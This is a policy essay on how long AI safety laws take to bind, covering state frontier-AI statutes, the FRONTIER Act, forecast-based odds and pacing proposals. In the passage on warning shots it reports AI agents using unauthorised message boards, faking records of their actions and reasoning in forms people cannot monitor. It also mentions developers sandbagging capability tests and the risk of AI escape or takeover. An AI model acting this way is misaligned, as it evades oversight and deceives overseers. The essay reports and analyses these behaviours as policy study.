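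No statute on AI could have worked that quickly, but the decision did not last. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 approved American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls altogether.

By then Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, had sued the government, and four House members from both parties had demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. Neither proves that the controls were unlawful. But a power over exports is an awkward basis for a safety rule, because a dangerous model can also do harm when an American uses it in the United States.

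Officials had no published standard to apply either. They first said Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's own AI plan, complained that the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Lau and colleagues add that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that month at the White House's request.

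The episode did produce some safety work. Anthropic blocked the jailbreak and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for judging how serious such weaknesses are. In September Trump argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, so Congress did not need to add controls. That power might be enough in an emergency if officials chose to use it, but a president who thought the danger was a hoax could decline to. It also would not oblige companies to test their models before an emergency.

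### Whether a warning would come in time

Someone who expects transformative AI soon can object that none of this history applies. After a bank panic or a poisoning, the government was still in charge and the damage had limits. If an advanced AI escaped human control, or gave one company or country a decisive advantage, lawmakers might not get another vote to correct the mistake. Even the 18 days Congress took to act in 2008 could be too long.

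The usual reply is that smaller incidents will probably come first, and legislators can respond to those. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said people might not be so lucky next time. Reuters reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed breaches by their own agents, so the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event.

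A small incident can warn people only if they notice it. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, two months before the attack, and that in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had successfully faked a record of its actions. METR described this faking as small in scale. Hobbhahn told senators that one OpenAI model had already reasoned partly in a form that people could not fully understand, and that researchers had no reliable way to monitor such reasoning. More capable AI may cause more incidents and leave less evidence of them.

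Even a warning that everyone notices has to come early enough for new law to bind in time. Suppose Congress had responded to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 at the speed of the earlier cases. Most duties would start to bind in April 2028 at the pace of the 1938 drug law, in August 2028 at that of the Patriot Act's bank checks, and in July 2029 at that of Sarbanes-Oxley's reports on financial controls. Half of the rules would be final in May 2032 at Dodd-Frank's pace. Only the drug law date falls before mid-2028, the latest date that Lifland and colleagues extrapolate for a superhuman AI researcher. All four fall before the Metaculus median of October 2032.

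The new-drug clause would have bound sooner because it needed no waiting period. A similar AI duty would bind in early April 2027, though the 1938 bill had a head start of more than four years.

Phil Aroneanu, who directs the campaign group Irreplaceable, wants to halt all frontier development so that Congress has time to write a good law. A less drastic option is to prepare for the next incident. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills. After an incident, its members would use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong and tell the rest of Congress.

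## Statutes written to bind sooner

California's SB 53 began to bind the largest AI developers 94 days after the governor signed it. It could take effect that soon because its duties required no further rulemaking and the state already had an attorney general to enforce them. But the law mostly requires companies to publish their own safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. US bills with more demanding requirements have so far failed, lost their strictest duties during the legislative process or set later effective dates.

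### Drafting choices that save time

The table lists the main ways to shorten a law's lead time. As before, P stands for passage, R for rules, E for building the enforcer and D for the waiting period.

| Drafting choice | What it shortens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-executing duty | R | Legislators must settle the details, and only another law can correct them |
| Early application date | D | Companies may comply badly or only on paper |
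| Existing enforcer | E | Its staff may lack the time or skill |
| Deadline for rules | R | Agencies often miss it, or neglect other work to meet it |
| Duty triggered by a measured capability | P, because the vote comes before the danger | Someone must measure the capability reliably and in time |
| Power for officials to update the law | P, for later changes | Officials can also use it to weaken the law |
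| Sunset clause (an expiry date) | P, because doubters risk less by voting yes | A duty may expire soon after it begins |

Self-executing duties work best when the company decides their content. A legislature can write "publish a safety plan and follow it" into a statute, and nobody has to define a safe model first. If the duty is to keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low, somebody has to define what is acceptable, and without a rule, companies would learn the definition in court.

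An early application date also leaves opponents less time to undo the law. In May 2024 Colorado passed an act against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Its duties were due to apply from February 2026, but legislators later moved the date to the end of June. In mid-May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notices, so the original duties never bound anyone. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

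A capability trigger lets a legislature vote now on a duty that starts later. For example, a law could require outside approval of new models once any model passes an agreed test of doing AI research alone. Legislators who think such a model is decades away would give up little by voting for the law. Shaoshan Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes similar triggers for robots, so that governments respond when data on robot use cross a set level. Liu adds that no widely adopted public system yet collects such data quickly enough. Triggers based on model capability have a similar problem, because a developer can use its most capable model internally for months before outsiders can test it. The developer would also have a reason to make the model do badly on the test.

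Sunset clauses can win votes, but they work badly for duties that take a long time to start. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended its transparency and audit duties after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). If the audits had taken two years to start, they would have run for only one year before needing renewal. Congress sometimes renews such provisions. It put expiry dates on many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers in 2001 and made most of those powers permanent in 2006.

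### The state laws on frontier AI

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, undergo yearly outside audits, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

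| Bill | Introduced | Governor's decision | Start of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Would have been January 2025, with audits from January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026, no compulsory audits |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | January 2027, no compulsory audits |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | Signed July 2026 | Audits from 2028 |

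After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first the bill mostly protected whistleblowers. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, after the experts reported, so those duties went from first draft to enforceable law in about six months.

The full effort took much longer. SB 53 began to bind 694 days after Wiener introduced SB 1047, or about 23 months:

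- SB 1047, from introduction to veto: 235 days
- the gap before SB 53: 100 days
- SB 53, from introduction to signature: 265 days
- the wait before it applied: 94 days

The failed bill and the gap after it account for nearly half of California's total time. The state still took much less than half the 5.3 years the EU needed to make its duties for general-purpose models enforceable.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

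SB 53 is stricter than a pure disclosure law because a company that ignores its own plan breaks the law. But the company writes the plan, and a vague plan is easier to follow than a precise one. The company can also change the plan later if it publishes a reason.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and was to take effect 90 days after signature. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would replace much of the text with wording closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about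 22 months after its introduction, partly because New York is setting up an office for it within its financial regulator.

Illinois went further than either by requiring independent audits in SB 315. The legislature had already passed the bill when the Great American AI Act draft came out on 4 June 2026, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The governor signed it in July, but it does not require the audits until 2028, about a year and a half later. Audit firms need some of that time to prepare, because few have ever examined a frontier developer.

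A bill that imposes only light duties can still fail. Utah's HB 286 would have required published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and, for some chatbots, child protection plans. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the next session.

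### When the FRONTIER Act's duties would start

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that stalled in committee this autumn, contains duties that would bind on the day of signature and one that might take years to bind. It divides companies into three groups. A "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

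| Duty | Who must comply | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new model by the time of release | All frontier developers | Signature |
| Tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Signature |
| Tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | When the department opens a reporting channel, due within 180 days |
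| Report every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | When the department opens a channel, due within 180 days |
| Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor to check compliance | Large developers | One year after signature |
| Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safety measures are adequate | Very large developers | One year after the first suitable verifier gets a licence |

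The Commerce Department would have 180 days to finish three sets of rules: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licensing rules for verifiers, and criteria for which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The bill requires the normal notice-and-comment procedure for all three, so the department would probably miss the deadline.

That duty would still start on time if the rule on safety frameworks were late. The bill itself lists what a framework must cover, including the developer's risk thresholds, its security against model theft and its response to incidents. But the developer mainly has to describe how it handles each subject. Until the department issued its minimum requirements, a developer could satisfy much of the law by accurately describing a weak policy.

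A late licensing rule would do more damage, because the date for verification depends on it. The department must write the rule, receive applications and license a verifier before the one-year period starts. If it met its deadline and licensed a verifier the same day, very large developers would have about 18 months from signature before they needed verification. If the rule took two and a half to four years, as the earlier studies suggest for rules of this kind, they would have three and a half to five years, plus the time needed to assess applicants. The bill sets no final date by which verification must begin regardless of when a verifier is licensed.

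Verification is also the bill's most demanding continuing duty. While the compliance auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The verifier must report at least every six months and can see unredacted records.

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that licensing competing verifiers avoids writing a single test method into the statute. Verifiers could improve their methods without a new law, and the department could revoke the licence of any whose methods became obsolete. This would make the law easier to update, but only after the slow first step. The department would also need enough expertise to tell a good verifier from a lenient one.

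The bill is less flexible about which companies it covers. Officials must review the thresholds at least every two years but can only raise them, and any change takes at least another 180 days to apply. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, recommends letting officials lower the compute threshold instead. The institute is preparing comments for the bill's sponsors.

The same post also welcomes a change to the June draft's revenue test. That draft applied its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded company that sold nothing could have trained frontier models without any duties. The July bill has no revenue test for its basic duties and counts spending as well as revenue for the heavier ones.

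The sponsors gave up some speed by changing the enforcer. The June draft used the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, and authorised $300 million for it over three years. The July bill creates a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and provides no money. The commerce secretary could fill the post without a Senate vote, so a confirmation fight like the one over the first head of the consumer finance bureau could not delay it. But the secretary could dismiss the under secretary at will. According to the Canary post, the official would also have no power to demand documents when investigating an incident. The Justice Department would use its existing lawyers to sue companies that broke the law.

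### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power needs no new rules. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The order would bind the company as soon as officials delivered it.

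The first step is a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement by the secretary. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The provisional order expires within 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding with reasons. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding.

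The timetable is tight if the company contests the order. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue the final order before the provisional one lapses. A secretary who missed that deadline could not issue a final order, which is possible only while a provisional one is in effect, and could issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts. Officials would therefore need to start preparing the full case on the first day.

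Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. This would keep a company from getting the order suspended through a quick lawsuit, but it could also leave a mistaken order in place for weeks. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The secretary would still have to learn of the danger. Only the licensed verifiers would be required to alert the secretary, and they would have 72 hours to do so. The Canary Institute estimates that they would cover only about five companies. Until the first verifiers began work, nobody would be required to alert the secretary. Incident reports would go to the under secretary, but the bill does not require the under secretary to pass them on.

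The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Officials who feared a catastrophe could act as fast as they did with the June export controls on Anthropic, but they would have to state their reasons and what would end the order. Fathom also wants the government to have milder powers to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

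### What would happen to the state laws

Under the July text, states could no longer adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws. The three areas do not mention whistleblowers, so California's protections for them might survive. The bill has no whistleblower protections of its own, and the advocacy group ARI criticises this omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

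This part of the bill has no delayed start, so it would take effect a year before the federal framework duty. California could no longer enforce its framework duty from the day the president signed the bill, and for the next 12 months no law in these states would require large developers to publish or follow a safety framework. Illinois's audits would also stop, or never begin. If Congress passed the bill in March 2028, for example, the Illinois audits would end within months of starting, and the federal compliance audits would not begin until March 2029. Congress could close the gap by leaving each state duty in force until the matching federal one applies.

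A court ruling could open a longer gap. Technology companies have often challenged state disclosure laws as compelled speech, and they could challenge the federal duties on the same grounds. According to the Canary post, if a court struck down those duties, the ban on state laws could remain, because the bill doesn't make the ban depend on them. Unlike the three-year freeze in the June draft, this ban would never expire. Fiefia thought even the freeze was too long, saying in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith reports.

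Trahan's November revision, which would let more protective state laws stand, could remove much of the problem. But it would also raise the question, noted in Broadband Breakfast, of who decides whether a state law is more protective. A 15-day reporting limit is weaker than a 72-hour one, but a framework duty already in force may protect people better than a stricter federal duty that starts next year.

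### Whether fast laws have to be light

Among the state laws, the first to bind requires the least outside scrutiny, and the one that requires audits delays them until 2028. But four bills are too few to establish that lighter laws bind sooner, and two of them fit that pattern poorly. SB 1047 would have begun to apply 94 days after signature, as SB 53 did, because both used California's normal start date for new laws. SB 1047's heavier duties did not lengthen the wait, but they probably contributed to the governor's veto. The RAISE Act's duties became lighter, yet its start date moved later.

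A few demanding legal requirements have taken effect quickly. The new-drug clause of 1938, which required evidence of safety before sale, applied immediately. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which required some services to pass a security assessment, took effect about a month after publication. Both are imperfect models for Congress, because the drug law followed a mass poisoning and the Chinese regulator could act without a legislature.

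In both cases officials could judge one product at a time, as the commerce secretary would under an emergency order, without first writing down what made every product safe. The drawback is that companies cannot know in advance what will satisfy the officials. Anthropic had the same problem with the export controls in June.

The 1938 law also limited how long the government could take to review a drug. A company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the review. A similar clause for AI could bind at once without letting a slow agency hold up every release. But an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through because it missed the deadline. A duty that applied only before sale would also not cover a model that a company used internally.

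## The odds that a law binds before transformative AI

A law that could bind within a year would probably do so before transformative AI arrives under any of the main forecasts. For a law that needs five years, the chance ranges from about one in nine to six in seven, depending on the forecast. These figures come from a simple model and depend heavily on some of its assumptions.

### A simple model

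Let L be the remaining lead time, counted from December 2026 to the enforcement date. For a bill that is already in draft, L is shorter than the full lead time, because part of that has passed. Let T be the time until transformative AI and p the chance that the law passes at all. Then

chance of binding in time = p × P(T > L)

where P(T > L) is the chance that transformative AI arrives after the law becomes enforceable. The simplest assumption about T is a constant yearly hazard: if transformative AI has not arrived yet, the chance that it arrives within the next year is always the same. The forecast's median, m years away, then works like a half-life:

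P(T > L) = 2^(−L/m)

The table gives this chance for a law that is certain to pass.

| Median date | m, in years | 1-year law | 2-year law | 3-year law | 5-year law | 7-year law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 1.6 | 65% | 42% | 27% | 11% | 5% |
| Mid-2030 | 3.6 | 82% | 68% | 56% | 38% | 26% |
| October 2032 | 5.9 | 89% | 79% | 70% | 56% | 44% |
| Mid-2050 | 23.6 | 97% | 94% | 92% | 86% | 81% |

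California's SB 53 imposed its first duties about a year after it was introduced, while the EU took just over five years to make its duties for general-purpose models enforceable.

These percentages are illustrations, and the four medians are forecasts of different events. The first two are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April dates for the automated coder, the third is Metaculus's date for the first general AI system, and the fourth is the expert panel's date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. If we include the panel's 20% chance that it does not, the five-year law's chance of binding before AGI rises from 86% to 89%.

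In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts something closer to transformative AI itself: when AI will be able to take over the world if its goals are wrong, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away. He used the same T > L reasoning to decide whether to write another book, which would need about five years to have an effect. He put the chance that transformative AI would come first at one in five, so the book kept about 80% of its expected value. A law that takes five years to bind would have the same 80% chance of binding in time if it passed.

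### The chance that a law passes

Nobody has a reliable figure for p. In September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. By early December, three of them were serious proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026): Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If each had a 20% chance of passing and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 49%. But the outcomes are not independent, because all three bills need votes from the same Congress and face the same president.

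A failed bill can also return, and the value of that depends on how much time is left. Suppose a law would bind three years from now if the next Congress passed it, that each failure adds two years, and that the bill has an even chance in every Congress. With q for the chance per Congress, the chance of binding in time is

q × 2^(−L/m) / (1 − (1 − q) × 2^(−2/m))

| Median date | One attempt only | Sponsors try in every Congress |
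|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 14% | 17% |
| Mid-2030 | 28% | 43% |
| October 2032 | 35% | 58% |
| Mid-2050 | 46% | 87% |

If the median forecast for transformative AI is 2028, nearly all of the chance that a law binds in time comes from the first attempt, so sponsors have a strong reason to accept a compromise. That reason is weaker if the median is 2050, because sponsors who lose a vote would have time to come back with a better bill.

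States can also try to pass frontier AI laws, and Lau and colleagues expect they may move faster than Congress. They report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. When one party controls both the legislature and the governorship, fewer opponents can block a frontier AI bill.

### Slippage and uncertainty

Delaying a law by a year multiplies its chance of binding before transformative AI by 2^(−1/m), where m is the number of years until the median arrival date. The delay cuts that chance by 35% if the median is mid-2028, 18% if it is mid-2030, 11% if it is October 2032 and 3% if it is mid-2050. Because the cut is proportional, laws that bind quickly lose the most percentage points, since they start with a higher chance. With the mid-2028 median, the chance falls from 65% to 42% for a law that would have taken one year to bind, and from 11% to 7% for one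 that would have taken five.

A law can also start on time and have little effect at first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. Developers could still release a model if the Center did not finish testing it by a deadline, so the requirement would bind only to the extent that the Center had enough staff to test models on time. L for such a law should run until the Center can test every frontier model, which may be well after the enforcement date.

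Uncertainty about L can raise the chance that a law binds in time. With a mid-2028 median, a law certain to take three years has a 27% chance. A law equally likely to take one year or five has a 38% chance, the average of 65% and 11%. The curve is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening, so finishing two years early raises the chance more than finishing two years late lowers it. With a 2050 median, the effect almost vanishes, and both laws have about a 92% chance.

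Agencies often finish rules years late and rarely finish years early, so a planner who is uncertain about L should usually raise its average too. If a law is equally likely to take one year or seven, the average is four years, and with a mid-2028 median for transformative AI, the law has a 35% chance of binding first. That is still higher than the chance for a law certain to take three years, but only because the first law has an even chance of binding within a year. A federal law that needs new rules has almost no chance of binding that soon.

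### Whether the hazard is constant

AI research might speed up as AI does more of it, in which case transformative AI would be unlikely next year and much more likely a few years later. To represent this, let the hazard rise in proportion to the time that has passed. With the same median, the chance becomes

P(T > L) = 2^(−(L/m)²)

| Median date | 1-year law, constant hazard | 1-year law, rising hazard | 5-year law, constant hazard | 5-year law, rising hazard |
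|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 65% | 76% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Mid-2030 | 82% | 95% | 38% | 26% |
| October 2032 | 89% | 98% | 56% | 61% |
| Mid-2050 | 97% | Over 99% | 86% | 97% |

The hazard is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. If it rises over time instead of staying constant, with the same median arrival date, the odds improve for a law that would bind before the median and worsen for one that would bind after it. A rising hazard can also make uncertainty about how long a law takes lower its odds instead of raising them. With an October 2032 median and a rising hazard, a law that takes exactly three years has an 84% chance of binding before transformative AI, while a law equally likely to take one year or five has a 79% chance.

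Published forecasts fit neither version well. Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI by presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. If just under three years of the current term remained when Kokotajlo made the forecast, the chance that such AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, is about 11% in this term, 15% in the next and 10% in the third. Halstead's August figures for the automated coder, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, imply about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year over the next five years.

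A falling hazard makes sense if the current boom either succeeds soon or runs out. The AI Futures Project told a reader that computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly later, which spreads the remaining probability over many years. This improves the odds for laws that take a long time to bind. On Halstead's figures, a law enforceable in January 2035 would have a 20% chance of coming before the automated coder, compared with 10% if his early hazard continued unchanged. Both forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic.

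The hazard also appears to fall if someone is unsure which forecast to believe. Someone who gives the four medians equal weight should average the chances in the first table, which gives a five-year law a 48% chance of binding before transformative AI. Averaging the medians first, to 8.7 years, and then applying the formula would give 67%, which is too optimistic because the distant 2050 date pulls the average up. The four medians describe different events, so the example shows only how to combine forecasts.

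### Fast progress and faster laws

So far the model treats T and L as unrelated, but rapid AI progress can cause alarming incidents, which can speed up a vote. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in mid-September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

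To see how much such a link could matter, suppose the median is equally likely to be mid-2028 or October 2032, and a law is equally likely to take one or five years.

- If the law is fast when AI is fast and slow when AI is slow, its chance of binding in time is 60%.
- If the two are unrelated, it is 55%.
- If the law is slow when AI is fast, it is 50%.

Rapid AI progress could either speed up or delay binding laws. It makes AI companies richer and more important to the economy, which gives politicians a reason not to restrain them. AP reports that President Trump sees the industry as an engine for the American stock market and has bristled at anything that could hinder it. Fast-growing companies can also hire away the specialists an agency needs. And in earlier crises, alarm shortened the time it took to pass laws far more than the time it took to write the rules under them.

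According to Hashim and colleagues, SI Force, the White House's new body on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December, three months after they signed the voluntary accord, to hire outside safety auditors. How long an enforceable version of the same duty would take to bind still depends on a statute.

### Laws that delay transformative AI

A law that slows AI development can improve the odds that later laws bind before transformative AI. In the model, adding a year to T has the same effect as cutting a year from L. If an early law delayed transformative AI by a year, a second law that needed five years to bind would have the same chance as a four-year law without the delay. That chance would be 18% instead of 11% with a mid-2028 median, and 46% instead of 38% with a mid-2030 median.

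AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four laws of this kind, in rough order of how much preparation they need.

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the companies publish.
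3. A ban on using recent models for AI research. Companies could use only models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
4. A cap on the risk each company may create, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group thinks the US government could impose pacing now with little setup, although some versions may need Congress. It prefers the fourth option if officials carry it out well, but that option takes longest to prepare and depends most on the assessors' judgement. The group recommends piloting all four in advance, so that a working version is ready when the government wants it. A pilot would shorten L without a vote on the final law.

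A country's rivals limit how long it can hold back. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It concludes that domestic pacing can gain at most about a year.

A pause also delays transformative AI by less than the length of the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models the period between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI, using the AI Futures Project's judgements as inputs. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, a leading country that pauses for 36 months and then resumes reaches top-expert-dominating AI at month 39.6. The delay is less than 22 months because chips keep accumulating during the pause and companies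 restart with far more computing power. By the same equations, a 12-month pause would delay it by only about five months.

To keep the whole delay from a pause, a law would also have to restrict research afterward. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models computing power as doubling every six months, so after a year's pause a company could repeat its original pace using one-eighth of its computing power for research instead of half. If the law held the company to one-eighth when research restarted, every later milestone would arrive exactly 12 months late.

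The delay is hardest to predict under a cap on risk, because companies must slow down until they have learned enough to meet it, and nobody knows how productive safety research is. With fixed shares of computing power, development takes a known time whether or not the safety research succeeds. In Gan's example, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, which takes at least 17 months to gain at his assumed productivity. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule can meet the cap and also limit the delay to 12 months. Officials would then have to choose between loosening the cap and letting a rival catch up.

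### A pause agreed between rivals

An agreement with China could add more time than a US law alone, but Gan's paper on agreements finds that such an agreement may become harder to keep each month. In his example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. Both countries then pause research while their computing power keeps growing. If the follower secretly resumed research a year into the pause, it would catch up in 8.6 months. If it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.7 months.

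The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme. Inspections must become more intensive to deter cheating, and under Gan's assumptions they cost more than the agreement is worth to either country after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also carried out the same verified safety research, cooperation could last 25.5 months. The values that each country places on survival and control are invented for the example, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the exact number of months.

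The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on a much longer pause. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. If the plan worked, even a law that took as long as the slowest parts of the EU AI Act would have years to spare. But the plan's five-year pause is much longer than the 31.8 months in Gan's most favourable case, so the two countries would need cheaper inspections, limits on new chips or some other way to make it last.

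### Gradual arrival

The model treats the arrival of transformative AI as a single day, but Ord compares it to hikers walking up into a cloud, who cannot agree on when they entered it although they were plainly outside it earlier. If arrival is gradual, whether a law binds in time depends on its purpose. A law that protects programmers' jobs is late once AI can replace them, while a law to prevent loss of control might still be useful then.

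If a law only has to bind before the end of Gan's 18-month period, rather than before the automated coder arrives, it has another year and a half. A law that takes five years to bind then has a 22% chance of being in time if the median date for the automated coder is mid-2028, up from 11%, and a 51% chance if the median is mid-2030, up from 38%. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the period, when capabilities grow fastest, so a law that started to bind a year after the automated coder arrived would still come before most of the danger.

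Relying on that extra time is risky. A law due in month 15 of the period would miss all of those dangerous months if it took effect three months late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees the automated coder has arrived, companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones. A legislature that waited for that agreement before voting could let the whole 18 months pass.

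### Priorities under longer timelines

A slow law may be worth more than a fast one if it does more good once it binds. If two laws are equally likely to pass, but one takes a year to bind and the other takes five, the slower law must do more than 2^(4/m) times as much good to be the better choice. The table leaves out a law's benefits before it binds and after transformative AI arrives.

| Median date | Times as much good, if both are equally likely to pass | Times as much good, if the fast law has a 50% chance and the slow one 20% |
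|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 5.7 | 14 |
| Mid-2030 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| October 2032 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Mid-2050 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

If the median forecast for transformative AI is 2028, a duty to publish safety plans could be a better use of effort than a demanding licensing system, even though licensing would be several times as effective. If the median is 2050, speed hardly matters, and the choice depends on the quality of the law and its chance of passing. Legislators could then wait for technical standards, and agencies could train inspectors and test their rules on a few companies first.

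Longer timelines also favour work whose benefits come through people. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who may hold much more powerful posts by 2035 or 2045. Ord mentions founding a research field or rising through a government department. He also warns against tailoring plans to present conditions. By 2035, other companies may lead the industry, China may have caught up in chips, and voters may want rules that seem extreme today. A coalition built around the current congressional leaders might be useless by then.

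People need not divide their effort in proportion to the odds. The first reply to Ord's post argues that most people should concentrate on short timelines even though the date is uncertain. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. In those cases the risk is higher and fewer people are prepared, so each person's work may matter more. It is also easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while slower projects often don't help if it comes soon. This last argument applies fairly well to legislation. A reporting duty that binds in 2027 will still apply in 2035 unless repealed, but a licensing system due to take effect in 2032 does nothing in 2028.

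Forethought accepts that short timelines are riskier and more neglected but thinks the argument omits too much. With more time, people who work on AI safety can raise money, train others and learn which measures work. The movement most of them come from has grown by 10–25% a year. Two contributors to the note separately estimated how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Both put its value 30–50% higher if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027. A sudden transition in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Both also put the value well higher for 2035 than for 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. They call the numbers rough guesses and say that on another day they might have ranked the dates differently.

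The note's advice therefore depends on who is acting and why. Experts who can start at once on preventing an AI takeover should focus on short timelines. Funders of such work should focus on dates closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing a small group from seizing power, should look beyond ten years. Applied to law, this advice would mean that experienced drafters work on bills that could bind in 2027 or 2028, while donors build up the institutes and training programmes that later regulators will need.

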